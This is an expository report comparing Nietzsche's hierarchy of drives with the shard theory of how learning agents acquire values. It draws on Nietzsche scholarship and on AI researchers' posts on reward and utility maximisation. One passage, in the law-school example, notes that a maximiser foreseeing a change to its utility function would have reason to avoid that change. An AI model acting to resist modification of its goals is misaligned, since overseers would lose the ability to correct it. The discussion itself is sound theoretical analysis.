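# Nietzsche's hierarchy of drives and the shard theory of learned values: a comparison

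## Two theories of a mind with many motives

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) described a person as a hierarchy of drives, which are lasting dispositions toward kinds of activity. Some drives rule and others serve. Shard theory comes from artificial intelligence research. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as an account of how a learning agent, human or artificial, acquires values. They described such an agent as a collection of "shards", circuits that form through training and influence decisions only in certain contexts. In both theories, a mind has many motives and no separate self that chooses between them. The theories differ on what a motive is, where it comes from and how it prevails over others. It is an open question whether either theory predicts that these motives will eventually become one.

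The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* gives the example of John, who eats a chocolate bar while on a diet. John has also lifted weights every day for forty years, so appetite is not his only motive. On the commonsense account, he has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and he reasons about which desires are good for him. Eating the bar is then a lapse by the reasoner.

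Nietzsche explains John's decision without a reasoner. On his account, John has a drive toward eating and another, perhaps, toward mastery of his body. The first makes the bar look like a comfort, the second makes it look like a defeat, and the contest between them determines what John decides, whatever reasons he gives afterwards. A shard theorist would instead ask about John's past. Sugar has triggered reward in his brain thousands of times, each time slightly strengthening the circuits that led him to eat it. Praise from training partners strengthened other circuits in the same way. The wrapper on the desk activates the sugar circuits, the gym bag by the door activates the others, and what John does depends on how strongly each set is active at that moment.

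No known published work compares the two theories directly. The comparison here is therefore this report's own, and it draws on Nietzsche's books and the scholarship about them, and on posts, interviews and experiments by AI researchers. There is also no sign that shard theory descends from Nietzsche. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, lists the theory's starting points as reinforcement learning and predictive processing, a theory that the brain predicts its own inputs.

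### Nietzsche's books and his notebooks

Nietzsche resigned his professorship of classical philology at Basel in 1879 because of his health. He then published a book almost every year until his collapse in January 1889. He developed most of his psychology of drives in that decade, and most of it appears in five books.

In section 119 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche writes of the drives that a person "can scarcely name even the cruder ones", let alone their strength and interplay. This limits any theory of drives. *The Gay Science* (1882, enlarged in 1887) describes mental life as mostly unconscious and full of contending instincts, with conscious thought as its mildest part. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche writes of the "order of rank" among a person's innermost drives and proposes that philosophers keep the word "soul" but use it for a "social structure of the drives and affects"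 (affects are emotional states such as anger or love). *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) adds a historical account in which social life blocks the outward expression of animal drives and so changes what they do inside a person. *Twilight of the Idols* (1888) returns to self-control and praises Goethe as a man who made himself whole.

*The Will to Power* is a selection from Nietzsche's notebooks, published by his sister Elisabeth, who took control of his papers after his collapse. She gave it the title of a major work he had announced but never written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, her arrangement had little basis in his surviving plans, and her anti-Semitism, which had distressed Nietzsche, also marred the editing. He wrote most of the sentences, but he did not select or order them, and he never decided to publish them. A passage from the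 notebooks can illustrate something he published, but it should not be the only evidence for a claim.

Section 481 of *The Will to Power* describes every drive as "a kind of lust to rule", with a perspective that it would impose on all the others as a norm. Section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, which Nietzsche published himself, makes nearly the same claim: "every drive wants to be master". That section gives weaker support to the idea that each drive would impose its perspective on the others, in the remark that each drive "attempts to philosophize in that spirit".

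Nietzsche's published books contain no treatise on drives. He wrote in short numbered sections, often in a voice other than his own, and what scholars call his drive theory is their reconstruction. Paul Katsafanas, one of the main scholars behind it, defines a drive in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013) as a disposition that gives its bearer an evaluative orientation. Others, including Stern (2015) in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, doubt that there is a theory to reconstruct. Any claim about what Nietzsche's theory predicts may therefore be wrong about people or about what Nietzsche thought.

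### The single maximiser that shard theory rejects

The founding texts of shard theory are posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve of them in a sequence dated July of that year, and the central essay, "The shard theory of human values", followed in early September. In an interview with Pope on his podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. This is why the posts often discuss babies and neural networks together.

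What they were reacting against was a picture of the agent as a maximiser, and the picture came in two versions. In one of them the agent maximises a utility function: a single scale that ranks all outcomes and stays the same across contexts. If u(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(o | a) the probability of that outcome after action a, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility,

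EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Everything the agent cares about sits in u. Turner had objected to this way of thinking before shard theory existed. On AXRP (2021) he called objective maximisation an unnatural frame for the properties people want from an advanced AI, because it has the agent survey the whole range of outcomes it could bring about and pick the best by one rule.

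In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), David Udell, who worked on the theory in its first summer, imagines a student who turns down the most prestigious law school that would admit her, because she dislikes her egoism and expects the school to strengthen it. Udell argues that her choice is mysterious on the standard model, since her utility function is fixed and the money she could earn would serve her other goals. But a maximiser that could foresee a change in its utility function would also have reason to avoid the change, since its later self would pursue something else. The example does count against a model in which values cannot change at all, but it leaves open whether the student was protecting a single scale of value or several motives that the change threatened.

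### Reward, and what it does to a learner

In the other version of the picture, the agent maximises its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that picks up trash, which is enough to introduce the few machine learning terms needed to understand the issue.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and feedback. The robot acts, and a person presses a button when trash lands in the can. The press produces a number, called the reward, which a training procedure uses to change the robot. The robot's decisions come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The network takes in camera images and outputs a probability for each possible action. This mapping from situations to actions is called the robot's policy.

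Now shrink the network to a single weight w, which has an effect only when the camera shows trash. The robot then grabs the trash with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)),

and at the start w = 0, so p = 0.5. Suppose it happens to grab, the trash goes into the can and the person presses the button, for a reward of r = 1. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase some quantity, here the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken. A gradient update moves the weights a step that way, and the reward scales the step. With one weight and a step size of 1 the rule after a grab is

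new w = w + r · (1 − p).

The weight goes from 0 to 0.5, and the chance of grabbing the next piece of trash rises from 50% to 62%. A second rewarded grab raises the chance to 71%. If nobody had pressed the button, r would have been 0 and the weight would have stayed at 0. A large network may have billions of weights, and one update can shift nearly all of them slightly.

This tiny robot only reacts to what it sees. A larger network may also learn a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it can use to predict the results of an action. With a world model, the robot can make plans about trash behind a closed door. It can also represent the person, the button and the effect of pressing it.

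Turner's argument starts from the fact that the reward, r, appears in the rule that changes the weight but not in the formula by which the robot acts. Training has built a tendency to grab trash. A tendency to seek button presses would be a separate one, and reward would strengthen it only if something like it were already active when the reward came. Many textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal, and Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the subject, had believed this too. He now proposed a test by which an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, choose the effect of pizza on its reward circuitry over the pizza itself. He predicted that most trained agents would fail this test.

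One reply to Turner is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that pursue it. He answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. This example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often. Turner also grants that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and in a footnote he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, though he does not equate pleasure with reward. He later limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, and withdrew the claim that reward in such methods always strengthens the computations that came before it. He also left aside language models, which are trained on a lot of text about reward before they receive any. His argument therefore removes a reason to expect that training will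 automatically produce one motive, the pursuit of reward, but it does not establish that training will produce many motives instead.

### Three ways the many could end

If a mind does have many motives, they could settle into at least three different arrangements, and John can illustrate all of them.

With **one ruling motive**, the other motives either serve it or vanish. Suppose John's ruling motive is his ambition to be strong. He still gets hungry, but he eats chocolate only before a heavy session, because the sugar helps him lift. His hunger now serves the ambition, and if he gave up the ambition, he would have no reason to eat on that schedule. Nietzsche's line that every drive wants to be master suggests a contest for this position, though the contest need not have a final winner.

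**One combined objective** has no winner. Several motives become terms of one fixed utility function, for example

U(o) = 0.7 · S(o) + 0.3 · E(o),

where S measures how strong an outcome leaves John and E how much he enjoys his food. Both motives survive as terms, but they now trade at a constant rate: John gives up a unit of strength only for more than 2.3 units of enjoyment, and he does so at his desk, at the gym and at his mother's table alike. Udell expects something close to this from shards that become good at negotiating with one another. He even denies that shards are an alternative to utility functions, and presents them as what a utility function looks like in a mind too small to hold a ranking of all possible worlds. Where the negotiation is poor he expects people like the drinker who carefully avoids the bar for a while and then goes on a binge.

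**Ordered plurality** means that several motives persist in a stable arrangement without forming one utility function. Suppose John declines a chocolate bar for tomorrow afternoon when asked at the gym, but accepts the same bar for the same afternoon when asked in the sweet shop. No single ranking of having the bar and not having it fits both answers. Yet he may have answered this way for decades, with the same motive prevailing in each place, and a friend could predict his answers. One can always make a utility function fit by counting "a bar chosen at the gym" and "a bar chosen in the shop" as different outcomes. But with enough such relabelling, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the claim that John has one no longer excludes anything. A combined objective differs from an ordered plurality only if outcomes are described without the circumstances that merely activated one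 motive or another.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human interests, argues that evolved agents, including humans, have a conglomerate of often inconsistent values, triggered by different contexts, rather than a single utility function. On this view, the inconsistency is useful because when a solution is extreme by one criterion, the others count against it. This is a reason why evolution might have left people with many values, but a weaker reason to expect that a mind able to inspect and revise its own motives would keep them plural.

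## What Nietzsche means by a drive

John's drive toward eating made the chocolate bar look like a comfort. Nietzsche regularly writes about drives in this way, although in everyday English a drive is a bodily push, such as hunger or thirst, and it is not obvious how a push could change the way something looks. He calls drives *Trieb* (drive) or *Instinkt* (instinct), and sometimes switches between the two words within a sentence. In section 32 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he writes that no drive exists without "some kind of knowing evaluation of the worth of its objective". In section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he writes that every drive wants to be master, has at some time done philosophy, and would like to present itself as the ultimate purpose of existence. In section 333 of *The Gay Science*, he describes drives as fighting one another and knowing very well how to hurt one another.

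Nietzsche describes drives as evaluating, philosophising and knowing how to hurt someone, which are things that people do. If he means this literally, each person contains many smaller persons. If he means it figuratively, a drive may be only a tendency to behave in a certain way, and then it is unclear why he chose such words. Scholars have defended both readings. Katsafanas proposes a different one, in which the whole person evaluates and the drives explain why the person evaluates as he does.

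### Drives as agents within the agent

In *Nietzsche and Metaphysics* (1995), Peter Poellner takes the language literally and argues that Nietzsche treats drives as agents in their own right, whereas a desire is only something an agent has. His evidence is that Nietzsche always explains how drives operate with words such as "interpreting", "commanding" and "obeying", which ordinarily imply consciousness. Nobody can interpret a text, for example, without being aware of it. Leslie Paul Thiele (1990) credits drives with agendas, worldviews and political relations with one another. Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick (2009) call them "proto-persons". Philosophers have long called such inner persons *homunculi*, Latin for "little men".

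A theory that explains the mind by positing homunculi, or little men inside it, can make two mistakes, which Riccardi distinguishes in *Virtuous Homunculi*. The first is to ascribe to a part of the mind something that only the whole can have. The usual example is pain, since a person is in pain but a subsystem of the person's brain is not. The second is to explain an ability by positing a part that already has it. If we say that John evaluates chocolate because a small evaluator inside him evaluates it, we have learned nothing about evaluating. Nietzsche mocks this second mistake in section 11 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. Kant had asked what makes a certain class of judgments possible, and Nietzsche paraphrases his answer as "by virtue of a faculty", meaning an ability to make them. It would be strange if Nietzsche had then built his own psychology on the same mistake.

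Clark and Dudrick reply with a strategy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One may explain a clever system by positing less clever parts, and explain those by still simpler ones, until the parts are so simple that a machine could replace them. Drives would then be agents of a sort without being full persons. Clark and Dudrick compare them to primates, which form ranked groups although no ape reflects on its own rank. Katsafanas answers that commanding and obeying are not clearly simpler than valuing something or resisting a temptation, the abilities they are meant to explain. Riccardi adds that apes perceive and feel, and could not form ranks otherwise. He also argues that the proposal conflicts with itself, because Dennett's series of simpler parts ends in ordinary causes, while Clark and Dudrick insist that the order among drives is more than causal. These objections count against drives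 that are nearly as clever as the person they belong to, but not against Dennett's strategy itself.

Katsafanas also argues that treating drives as little persons does not fit Nietzsche's other views. Nietzsche wanted to overturn the common idea of the self, and if each drive were a self, he would only have added more selves. This argument is weaker. Stern points out that in section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil* Nietzsche recommends thinking of the soul as a multiplicity of subjects. Treating drives as warring persons would also serve Nietzsche's purpose well enough, since he was attacking the belief that a single mind deliberates and then acts on its decision.

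Some of the evidence that Nietzsche's drives are little persons is less relevant than it looks. In notebooks from the mid-1880s, Nietzsche describes the human body as an alliance of living beings, each with a will of its own, and even calls these beings "intelligences". Riccardi observes that such notes typically concern tiny organisms or cells and do not mention drives. In the published books, drives replace these beings as the basic components, and most of the biology disappears. But section 333 of *The Gay Science* was published and is about drives, and Poellner reads it correctly. He concluded that Nietzsche's remarks about unconscious drives are ultimately indefensible. A reader who wants a usable theory from Nietzsche has to set some of his sentences aside.

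### Drives as dispositions

Christopher Janaway and Richard Schacht both read Nietzsche's drives as dispositions. A disposition is a fact about what something would do in the right circumstances, so a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Janaway defines a drive as "a relatively stable tendency to activate behavior of some kind", and Schacht applies the word to any firmly established and fairly specific disposition, however the person acquired it. On this reading, a drive is a familiar kind of thing, not a little person inside the mind who would also need explaining.

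However, this definition covers too much. Katsafanas imagines having a firm disposition to scratch his head while thinking, and another to forget his keys every morning. Schacht's definition would seem to count both as drives. But forgetting one's keys does not evaluate anything or offer a perspective on the world. Someone who defines drives as mere dispositions still has to explain which dispositions evaluate, and how.

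John Richardson tries to explain how drives can have goals and values without being conscious. In *Nietzsche's New Darwinism* (2004), he defines a drive as a disposition that was selected because it produced a certain result. If animals with a disposition to look for food ate better than others and left more offspring, the disposition exists today because it led to eating. In that sense eating is its goal, although no animal had to foresee anything. Richardson identifies a drive's values with its goals. On this definition, a tendency to forget one's keys is not a drive to forget them, because no selection favoured forgetting them.

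Katsafanas objects with the case of an ascetic who regards sex as bad and celibacy as good, though natural selection has presumably given him a strong disposition toward sex. If his values are the goals of his selected dispositions, then he values sex and does not value celibacy, which is the reverse of what most people would say about him. Richardson accepts this consequence. On his reading, Nietzsche thinks that the values that really move us are built into our bodies, and that the ones we put into words are secondary. Katsafanas concedes that one can read Nietzsche this way, but he finds the consequence unacceptable because it seems essential to a value that it can conflict with a person's inclinations. Riccardi objects instead that if drives are purely biological, it is hard to see how they could be the basic terms of a psychology.

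Richardson had suggested a better answer in an earlier book, *Nietzsche's System* (1996), where he wrote that value lies in how things matter to someone, and so depends on feeling. Katsafanas starts from that suggestion.

### Drives as sources of an evaluative orientation

On Katsafanas's definition, a drive produces an evaluative orientation, which is a pattern of noticing, feeling and judging that makes some things look worth pursuing and others worth avoiding. The simplest part of this pattern is attention. A hungry person walking down a street notices the restaurants and the passers-by who are eating, but an hour after lunch the same person barely notices them.

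Drives and emotions can also change what a person seems to see. Katsafanas illustrates this with a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. A mother thinks that her son has married beneath him, and finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, rude and tiresomely juvenile. She is honest enough to suspect herself of snobbery and jealousy, so she decides to look again, and gradually comes to find the younger woman refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch rules out any change in the daughter-in-law's behaviour by letting us suppose that she has emigrated or died in the meantime, so that the mother is only thinking about her. While the jealousy lasted, the mother saw a juvenile gesture, rather than a neutral movement of the hand that she then judged to be juvenile.

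In this story the mother evaluates, and her jealousy explains why her evaluation is negative. The jealousy is not a separate evaluator inside her. Katsafanas likewise says that a drive in isolation cannot interpret or evaluate anything. As part of a whole organism it can, in the sense that it causes the organism to see things in a way that amounts to an evaluation.

This solution is attractive, but Riccardi doubts that it fully removes the difficulty. Anyone who divides the mind into parts has to explain what each part does, and adding that the parts belong to an organism does not explain this. Stern raises the same problem for the phrase "making salient". A writer who italicizes a phrase makes it salient, and to do so he must have read it and guessed how the reader will respond. If the hunger drive makes food salient in a similar way, it must already have perceived the food, and the account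 is again treating the drive as a little person. If the phrase only means that hungry people tend to notice food, the account is far from what Nietzsche wrote. That reading still seems acceptable for a theory of motivation, since a process can bias attention without first surveying what there is to attend to.

Katsafanas later expanded the account in *The Nietzschean Self* (2016), adding a definition of valuing that deals with the ascetic. A person values something if and only if (1) a drive gives the person a positive feeling toward it, and (2) the person does not disapprove of having that feeling. The ascetic's attitude toward sex meets the first condition but not the second. The disapproval may itself come from another drive, so the definition does not reintroduce a reasoner above the drives. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews severely criticizes its treatment of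 consciousness but finds the chapter on drives "much more successful". It does question Katsafanas's agreement with another scholar that drives can "recruit" emotions, because it is unclear how a drive could do this if it simply is a disposition to have them.

### Aim and object

Katsafanas shows how a drive differs from a reaction with the example of a habitually aggressive man queuing in a shop. Nobody has provoked him. When he reaches the till, the cashier seems distracted, and he takes this as a personal snub that deserves a rude remark, which he makes. He was already aggressive when he arrived, and his aggression leads him to see an ordinary lapse of attention as an insult.

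Katsafanas describes such cases with two terms borrowed from Sigmund Freud, "aim" and "object." The aim of a drive is the kind of activity it is directed toward, and it distinguishes one drive from another. The object is the particular thing on which the person exercises the drive at a given time. The aim of the man's drive is aggression, and its object this afternoon is the cashier. If he had driven straight home instead, the object might have been a driver who pulled in front of him. Objects are replaceable because the drive is toward the activity, and any object that allows the activity will do.

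Many ordinary desires, unlike drives, are responses to something in the surroundings. Someone who passes an ice cream shop on a hot day may want an ice cream only because of the shop. Freud distinguished drives from such responses in two ways. A drive originates within the organism, and it acts as a constant force, which means that it keeps returning even though it is not always active. Hunger goes away after a meal, but it will return whether or not there is food in sight.

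Unlike a project, then, a drive is not finished once it is satisfied. If John's drive toward mastery of his body had a particular barbell as its aim, he would be finished once he had lifted it. Since its aim is an activity, he loads a heavier one. If the gym closed, the same drive might find another object in fasting or cold baths. Aims need to be named carefully, though. Riccardi gives nourishment as the aim of the hunger drive and a ham sandwich as its object. But nourishment is a result of eating, and a person can eat with great appetite and get little nourishment. If aims are activities, the aim here is eating.

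The distinction also gives an outsider some means of identifying a drive, which is to watch what happens when its object disappears. If the man in the queue has a grudge against this cashier, he will not be rude to a different one, but if he has an aggressive drive, he will turn it on someone else. A single occasion would not settle the matter, because other drives may prevail for a time, and a person with an aggressive drive does not always want to be aggressive.

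### Dreams and laughter in *Daybreak* 119

Nietzsche's fullest argument that drives interpret the world is in section 119 of *Daybreak*. A sleeping person receives much the same stimuli every night: the movement of blood and intestines, the pressure of an arm or the bedclothes, the sound of church bells and of people coming home late. Yet one night's dream is full of tenderness and tears, another is humorous, and another is a long and gloomy search. Because the stimuli hardly differ, Nietzsche attributes the variation to the drives. He argues that a different drive was seeking activity each night, and that the dreamer's imagination supplied the stimuli with causes that gave this drive something to do.

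The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because other things also vary from night to night, such as what the sleeper remembers of the day. The example does show that a stimulus can leave much of a dream's content undetermined, and that the sleeper supplies the rest without choosing to.

Nietzsche then applies the same idea to waking life. Suppose several people each notice someone laughing at them in a marketplace. One hardly registers it, another gets angry, a third worries about what is wrong with him, a fourth thinks about the nature of laughter, and a fifth is pleased. The laughter is the same in every case, and according to Nietzsche each person's response depends on which drives are active. He writes that there is "no essential difference between waking and dreaming", although he grants that waking life allows less freedom of interpretation. Katsafanas takes this qualification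 seriously. In a dream the sound of a bell can turn into beautiful music, whereas in the marketplace the laugh remains a laugh and only its significance varies.

The section's dream example is stronger evidence than its marketplace example. The marketplace example compares several people, who differ in their upbringing, beliefs and past embarrassments as well as their drives, and any of these could explain their different responses. The dream example compares one person on different nights. Most things about him stay the same, so it is easier to believe that the change lies in which of his motives is active.

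Nietzsche returned to the subject in *Twilight of the Idols* and made a bolder claim. When a cannon goes off near a sleeping man, he dreams a story that explains the shot, and the shot enters his dream only after the story is ready. Nietzsche writes that we do just the same when awake. As Stern notes, this suggests that no perception reaches consciousness until a drive has supplied a cause for it, which is a much stronger claim than that drives colour what we perceive. He criticises Katsafanas for using the milder passage to support a mild interpretation without acknowledging that the later passage is stronger. The criticism is fair, but both passages imply that drives influence how things appear to us, and a reader can accept that without deciding how far the influence goes.

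### Knowing what one does without knowing why

Nietzsche writes in *Daybreak* that "all actions are essentially unknown". This sounds absurd, since the man in the queue knows that he is being rude. On a modest interpretation, Nietzsche may mean that people often act without paying attention, as an expert pianist plays without thinking about his fingers. But the pianist still knows what he is doing and can attend to his fingers whenever he likes. Nietzsche may also mean that people are often wrong about their motives, which is true, but Kant and many others had already said so.

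Katsafanas draws a more interesting claim from earlier writers on animal instinct. Some of them thought that an animal acting on instinct is like a clock, unaware of what it does. Others thought that it knows what it is doing but not what the action is for. A cuckoo, for example, is excited by the sight of a certain kind of nest and drops her egg into it, with no notion that another bird will come and sit on the egg. On this second view, an animal does A in order to bring about G, and it knows that it is doing A but not that it is doing so to bring about G.

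We can test for this kind of ignorance by breaking the connection between A and G. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food stops pressing when food no longer comes, so it seems to know what the lever is for. A solitary wasp stores grubs beside her eggs as food for larvae she will never see, but she goes on storing them even when her eggs have clearly perished, which suggests she doesn't know what the grubs are for.

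Arthur Schopenhauer, the philosopher who influenced Nietzsche most on this subject, extended the idea to human love. A man in love thinks constantly about one woman, plans their meetings with care and believes she would make him happier than anyone else could. According to Schopenhauer, the reproductive drive causes this belief, and the purpose of all the man's thinking and planning is a child, though he is unaware of this purpose and may not even want a child.

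Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche has the same structure in mind. The man in the queue can explain his remark by saying that the cashier snubbed him, and he may reflect on whether the snub was serious enough to deserve it. But his own drive led him to see the insult, so more reflection of this kind will not free him from the drive's influence. Murdoch's story shows that he is not entirely trapped. The mother did discover how jealousy was affecting her, but she questioned her own motives before she looked at her daughter-in-law again.

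In a note about Schopenhauer, Katsafanas raises a problem with this account: why should we say that the lover's real purpose is reproduction rather than love? Natural selection may have favoured falling in love because it leads to children, but that does not make children the purpose of the person who falls in love. We can say that someone is ignorant of his end only if we have grounds for ascribing that end to him. We could have such grounds for the man in the queue, because if he finds a new insult wherever he goes, aggression explains his behaviour better than the insults do.

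### Stern's objection

Stern claims that Nietzsche gave incompatible answers to the basic questions about drives, and often argued for several of them, so anyone who extracts a single theory has to ignore part of what Nietzsche published.

One set of contradictions concerns what a drive is. Nietzsche's examples include emotions such as anger and hope, character traits such as stubbornness, social impulses such as revenge and obedience, and intellectual activities such as doubting and analysing. He even mentions a drive for "gentle sunlight and little talking". Modern scholars' favourite example is hunger, but Nietzsche treats it as a drive only once in his published works, in *Daybreak* 119, where his point is that it is not typical. He also does not keep drives separate from emotions, and in different places he treats revenge as a drive, an emotion and the consequence of an emotion.

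A second difficulty is that Nietzsche holds in *Daybreak* that we can barely name our own drives, yet he confidently explains the characters of famous individuals and whole peoples by their drives. He also gives conflicting accounts of how drives relate to conscious thought. In section 129 of *Daybreak*, conscious deliberation is one important motive competing with others that are invisible to us. In *Twilight of the Idols*, the will "no longer moves anything" and merely accompanies events, so deliberation cannot be a motive that sometimes wins. In *The Gay Science* 333, understanding is only a certain behaviour of the drives toward one another. Stern also shows that changes of mind cannot explain these conflicts, because most of the competing views recur from *Daybreak* to *Twilight of the Idols*.

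The variety of Nietzsche's examples is perhaps the least damaging of these points, because dispositions with very different aims can still be of the same type. Revenge and doubting, for example, are both activities that a person might seek out repeatedly. Riccardi describes a drive by four features that could apply to all of these examples: it urges a person to act, it produces feelings, it embodies an evaluation, and it has an aim distinct from its objects. A brief fit of anger has no such distinct aim, so it would not count as a drive on this definition, even if Nietzsche sometimes calls it one. The definition is therefore more consistent than his usage.

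Nietzsche could also partly resolve the conflict about knowledge by holding that introspection is a poor guide to drives and that observing a person's life is a better one. A man's friends, for example, may see that he picks a quarrel wherever he goes, while he sees only a series of insults. But this does not cover Nietzsche's more extreme statements, such as the claim in section 335 of *The Gay Science* that every action is unknowable, and it does not show that his diagnoses of other people were correct.

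Mollison (2023), in *A Leibniz-Informed Approach to Nietzsche's Drive Psychology*, draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz to defend Nietzsche against the objection that his drives are little persons. If perceiving requires only carrying information about one's surroundings, then a thing need not be a person to perceive. An amoeba adjusts its course in response to stimuli, and plants put some of their needs before others. A drive could therefore respond to its environment and have an aim without being conscious. This makes sense of Nietzsche's claim that drives interpret, but it does much less to explain his claim that they know how to hurt one another.

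Mollison finds broad agreement among scholars that drives are dispositions toward goal-directed behaviour, that they produce feelings connected with their goals, and that the dominant ones direct a person's thinking. He also cites Stern and agrees with him in part, since he is not convinced that Nietzsche had a fully developed theory of how drives come to be ranked or how they give rise to values, and he allows that the texts alone may not determine the best interpretation. Neither Mollison nor Katsafanas resolves the contradictions Stern lists in what Nietzsche says about drives and conscious thought. Katsafanas, who wrote two years before Stern, holds that drives and conscious thought can influence each other. This view is defensible, and Nietzsche sometimes held it, but he also denied it.

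### What a comparison with shards needs

The comparison with shard theory depends on four claims, which Nietzsche's texts support to different degrees. It can leave many of the questions above open, including whether consciousness ever causes an action and whether every perception is the work of a drive.

The best-supported claim about Nietzsche's drives is that a person has many of them and that what the person does depends on the contest between them. Even Stern accepts this, and he also accepts that conscious deliberation does not accurately reflect the contest. He calls these "coarse claims" and thinks they are the most one can get from Nietzsche.

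*Daybreak* 119, *Twilight of the Idols* and *Human, All Too Human* 32 also firmly support the claim that drives affect how a person sees and values things, though they leave unclear how strong the effect is. Katsafanas, not Nietzsche, specifies that the whole organism does the evaluating. His version is preferable because it keeps the effect without positing inner persons, but it is a reconstruction, and section 333 of *The Gay Science* counts against it.

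Nietzsche says many times that people are usually ignorant of the ends their drives serve. The evidence for this view is good if it means that such ends are hard to discover by introspection. If they were wholly unknowable, nobody could say which drives a person has, and there would be nothing to compare.

The least secure claim is that a drive lasts and keeps its aim while its objects change. The terms "aim" and "object" are Freud's. Nietzsche does write in *Daybreak* 119 of drives that want to exercise and discharge themselves, which fits an aim better than an attachment to any particular object. But Stern points out that one of the passages Katsafanas quotes in support, on how a drive retouches the world to suit itself, is about a *Hang*, a word closer to "inclination" or "taste" (*Beyond Good and Evil* 230). The claim still belongs in the definition because, without a stable aim, the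 man in the queue would only have a collection of separate habits, one for cashiers and another for drivers, each with its own trigger.

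## What shard theory means by a shard

Shard theory starts with separate habits, which do not yet make up a drive, and tries to explain how they could grow into something worth calling a value. In "The shard theory of human values", Pope and Turner define a shard as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A computation is any process in a brain or an artificial network that turns inputs into outputs. A computation belongs to a shard if it influences decisions, becomes active only on certain inputs, and exists because similar activity led to reward in the past.

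The notice from CHAI gives friendship as an example. Suppose a woman tells a joke, her friend smiles, and the smile triggers reward in the woman's brain. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, perhaps the decision to see this friend and the idea of telling a joke. Researchers call this step credit assignment, because the learner has to work out which of its recent computations led to the reward. After enough such experiences she has a friendship shard, which makes her more likely to call the friend when she has a free Saturday.

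The context here includes both the free Saturday and her thinking of the friend. On AXRP, Pope said that contexts range from simple facts about a person's surroundings to what the person is thinking about. For example, a shard might activate when someone is thinking rudely and push his next thoughts toward politeness, even though nothing around him has changed.

Pope also distinguished two ways values affect decisions. They influence which plans occur to a person and how the person ranks them. Someone wondering how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks first of the fire brigade. He does not think of an explosion that would throw her body clear, although that would also get her out. Katsafanas similarly argues that drives affect what a person notices before deliberation begins.

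Whether a circuit belongs to a shard depends on how it arose as well as on what it does now. Richardson's definition of a drive is also historical, since he requires that natural selection favoured the disposition because of its results. But in shard theory the relevant history is that of one learner rather than a species. John can therefore have a shard for lifting barbells even though natural selection never favoured lifting them.

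Pope and Turner's definition may also cover too much, as Schacht's definition of a drive does. If someone has ever scratched his head and it seemed to help him think, reward may have strengthened the habit, but few people would call it a value. Pope answers that people endorse some of their motives more than others, partly because of how other people respond to those motives. A programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, but she would not want one that made her a worse person. This is close to Katsafanas's requirement that a person who values something must not disapprove of the feeling behind it. For both writers, the approval can come from further motives, so neither needs a separate judge above them.

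### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our perceiving and planning, learns nearly everything from scratch. Pope qualified this on AXRP, saying that the genome lays out the brain's regions and directly specifies some behaviour, such as keeping the heart beating and probably flinching from pain. Infants may also have an inborn tendency to look at faces. But the genome does not contain an understanding of language, or a circuit that makes a person want ice cream on seeing it. The argument is that each brain forms its concept of ice cream, or of death, in its own way and at no fixed location, so the genome could not easily attach a desire or a fear to it. Twin studies find that many values are partly heritable, which makes a strong version of this assumption hard to defend.

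They also assume that the brain learns by predicting its own inputs. This is called *self-supervised* learning because no teacher supplies the right answers. The brain predicts what it will see in the next second, and what it then sees serves as the right answer. According to Pope, the brain makes such predictions over several timescales and about the body as well as the outside world. It may predict whether the person will soon be ill, for example. By learning to make these predictions, it acquires a world model.

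The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning, with rewards that come at first from simple inborn circuits, such as one that responds to sugar. Other things can then become rewarding by association. If a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually works as a reward on its own.

Pope's evidence comes partly from comparisons between brains and language models. Researchers have recorded brain activity in people processing a text, given the same text to a language model, and looked for a linear mapping from the model's internal activity to the recordings. The mapping predicts the recordings much better from a trained model than from an untrained one. This suggests that brains and language models represent language in similar ways, perhaps because both learn by prediction. It is weaker evidence that they acquire values in similar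 ways, since a mind could represent the word "juice" as a language model does and still have an inborn liking for juice.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. At first she has almost no world model. She happens to grab a pouch of juice in front of her and drink from it, and the sugar triggers reward. Her brain strengthens whatever computations produced the grab. After some repetitions she has a reflex to move her arm toward a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. If the pouch is behind her, the reflex does nothing.

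A little later she can keep track of things that are out of sight. She has seen the pouch behind her, and she turns round, perhaps by accident. Seeing the pouch again triggers the old reflex, so she grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens both the grab and the turn that came before it. When she turned, her brain was representing the juice as behind her, so this representation becomes part of what triggers the turn. Next time, remembering the pouch may be enough to make her turn.

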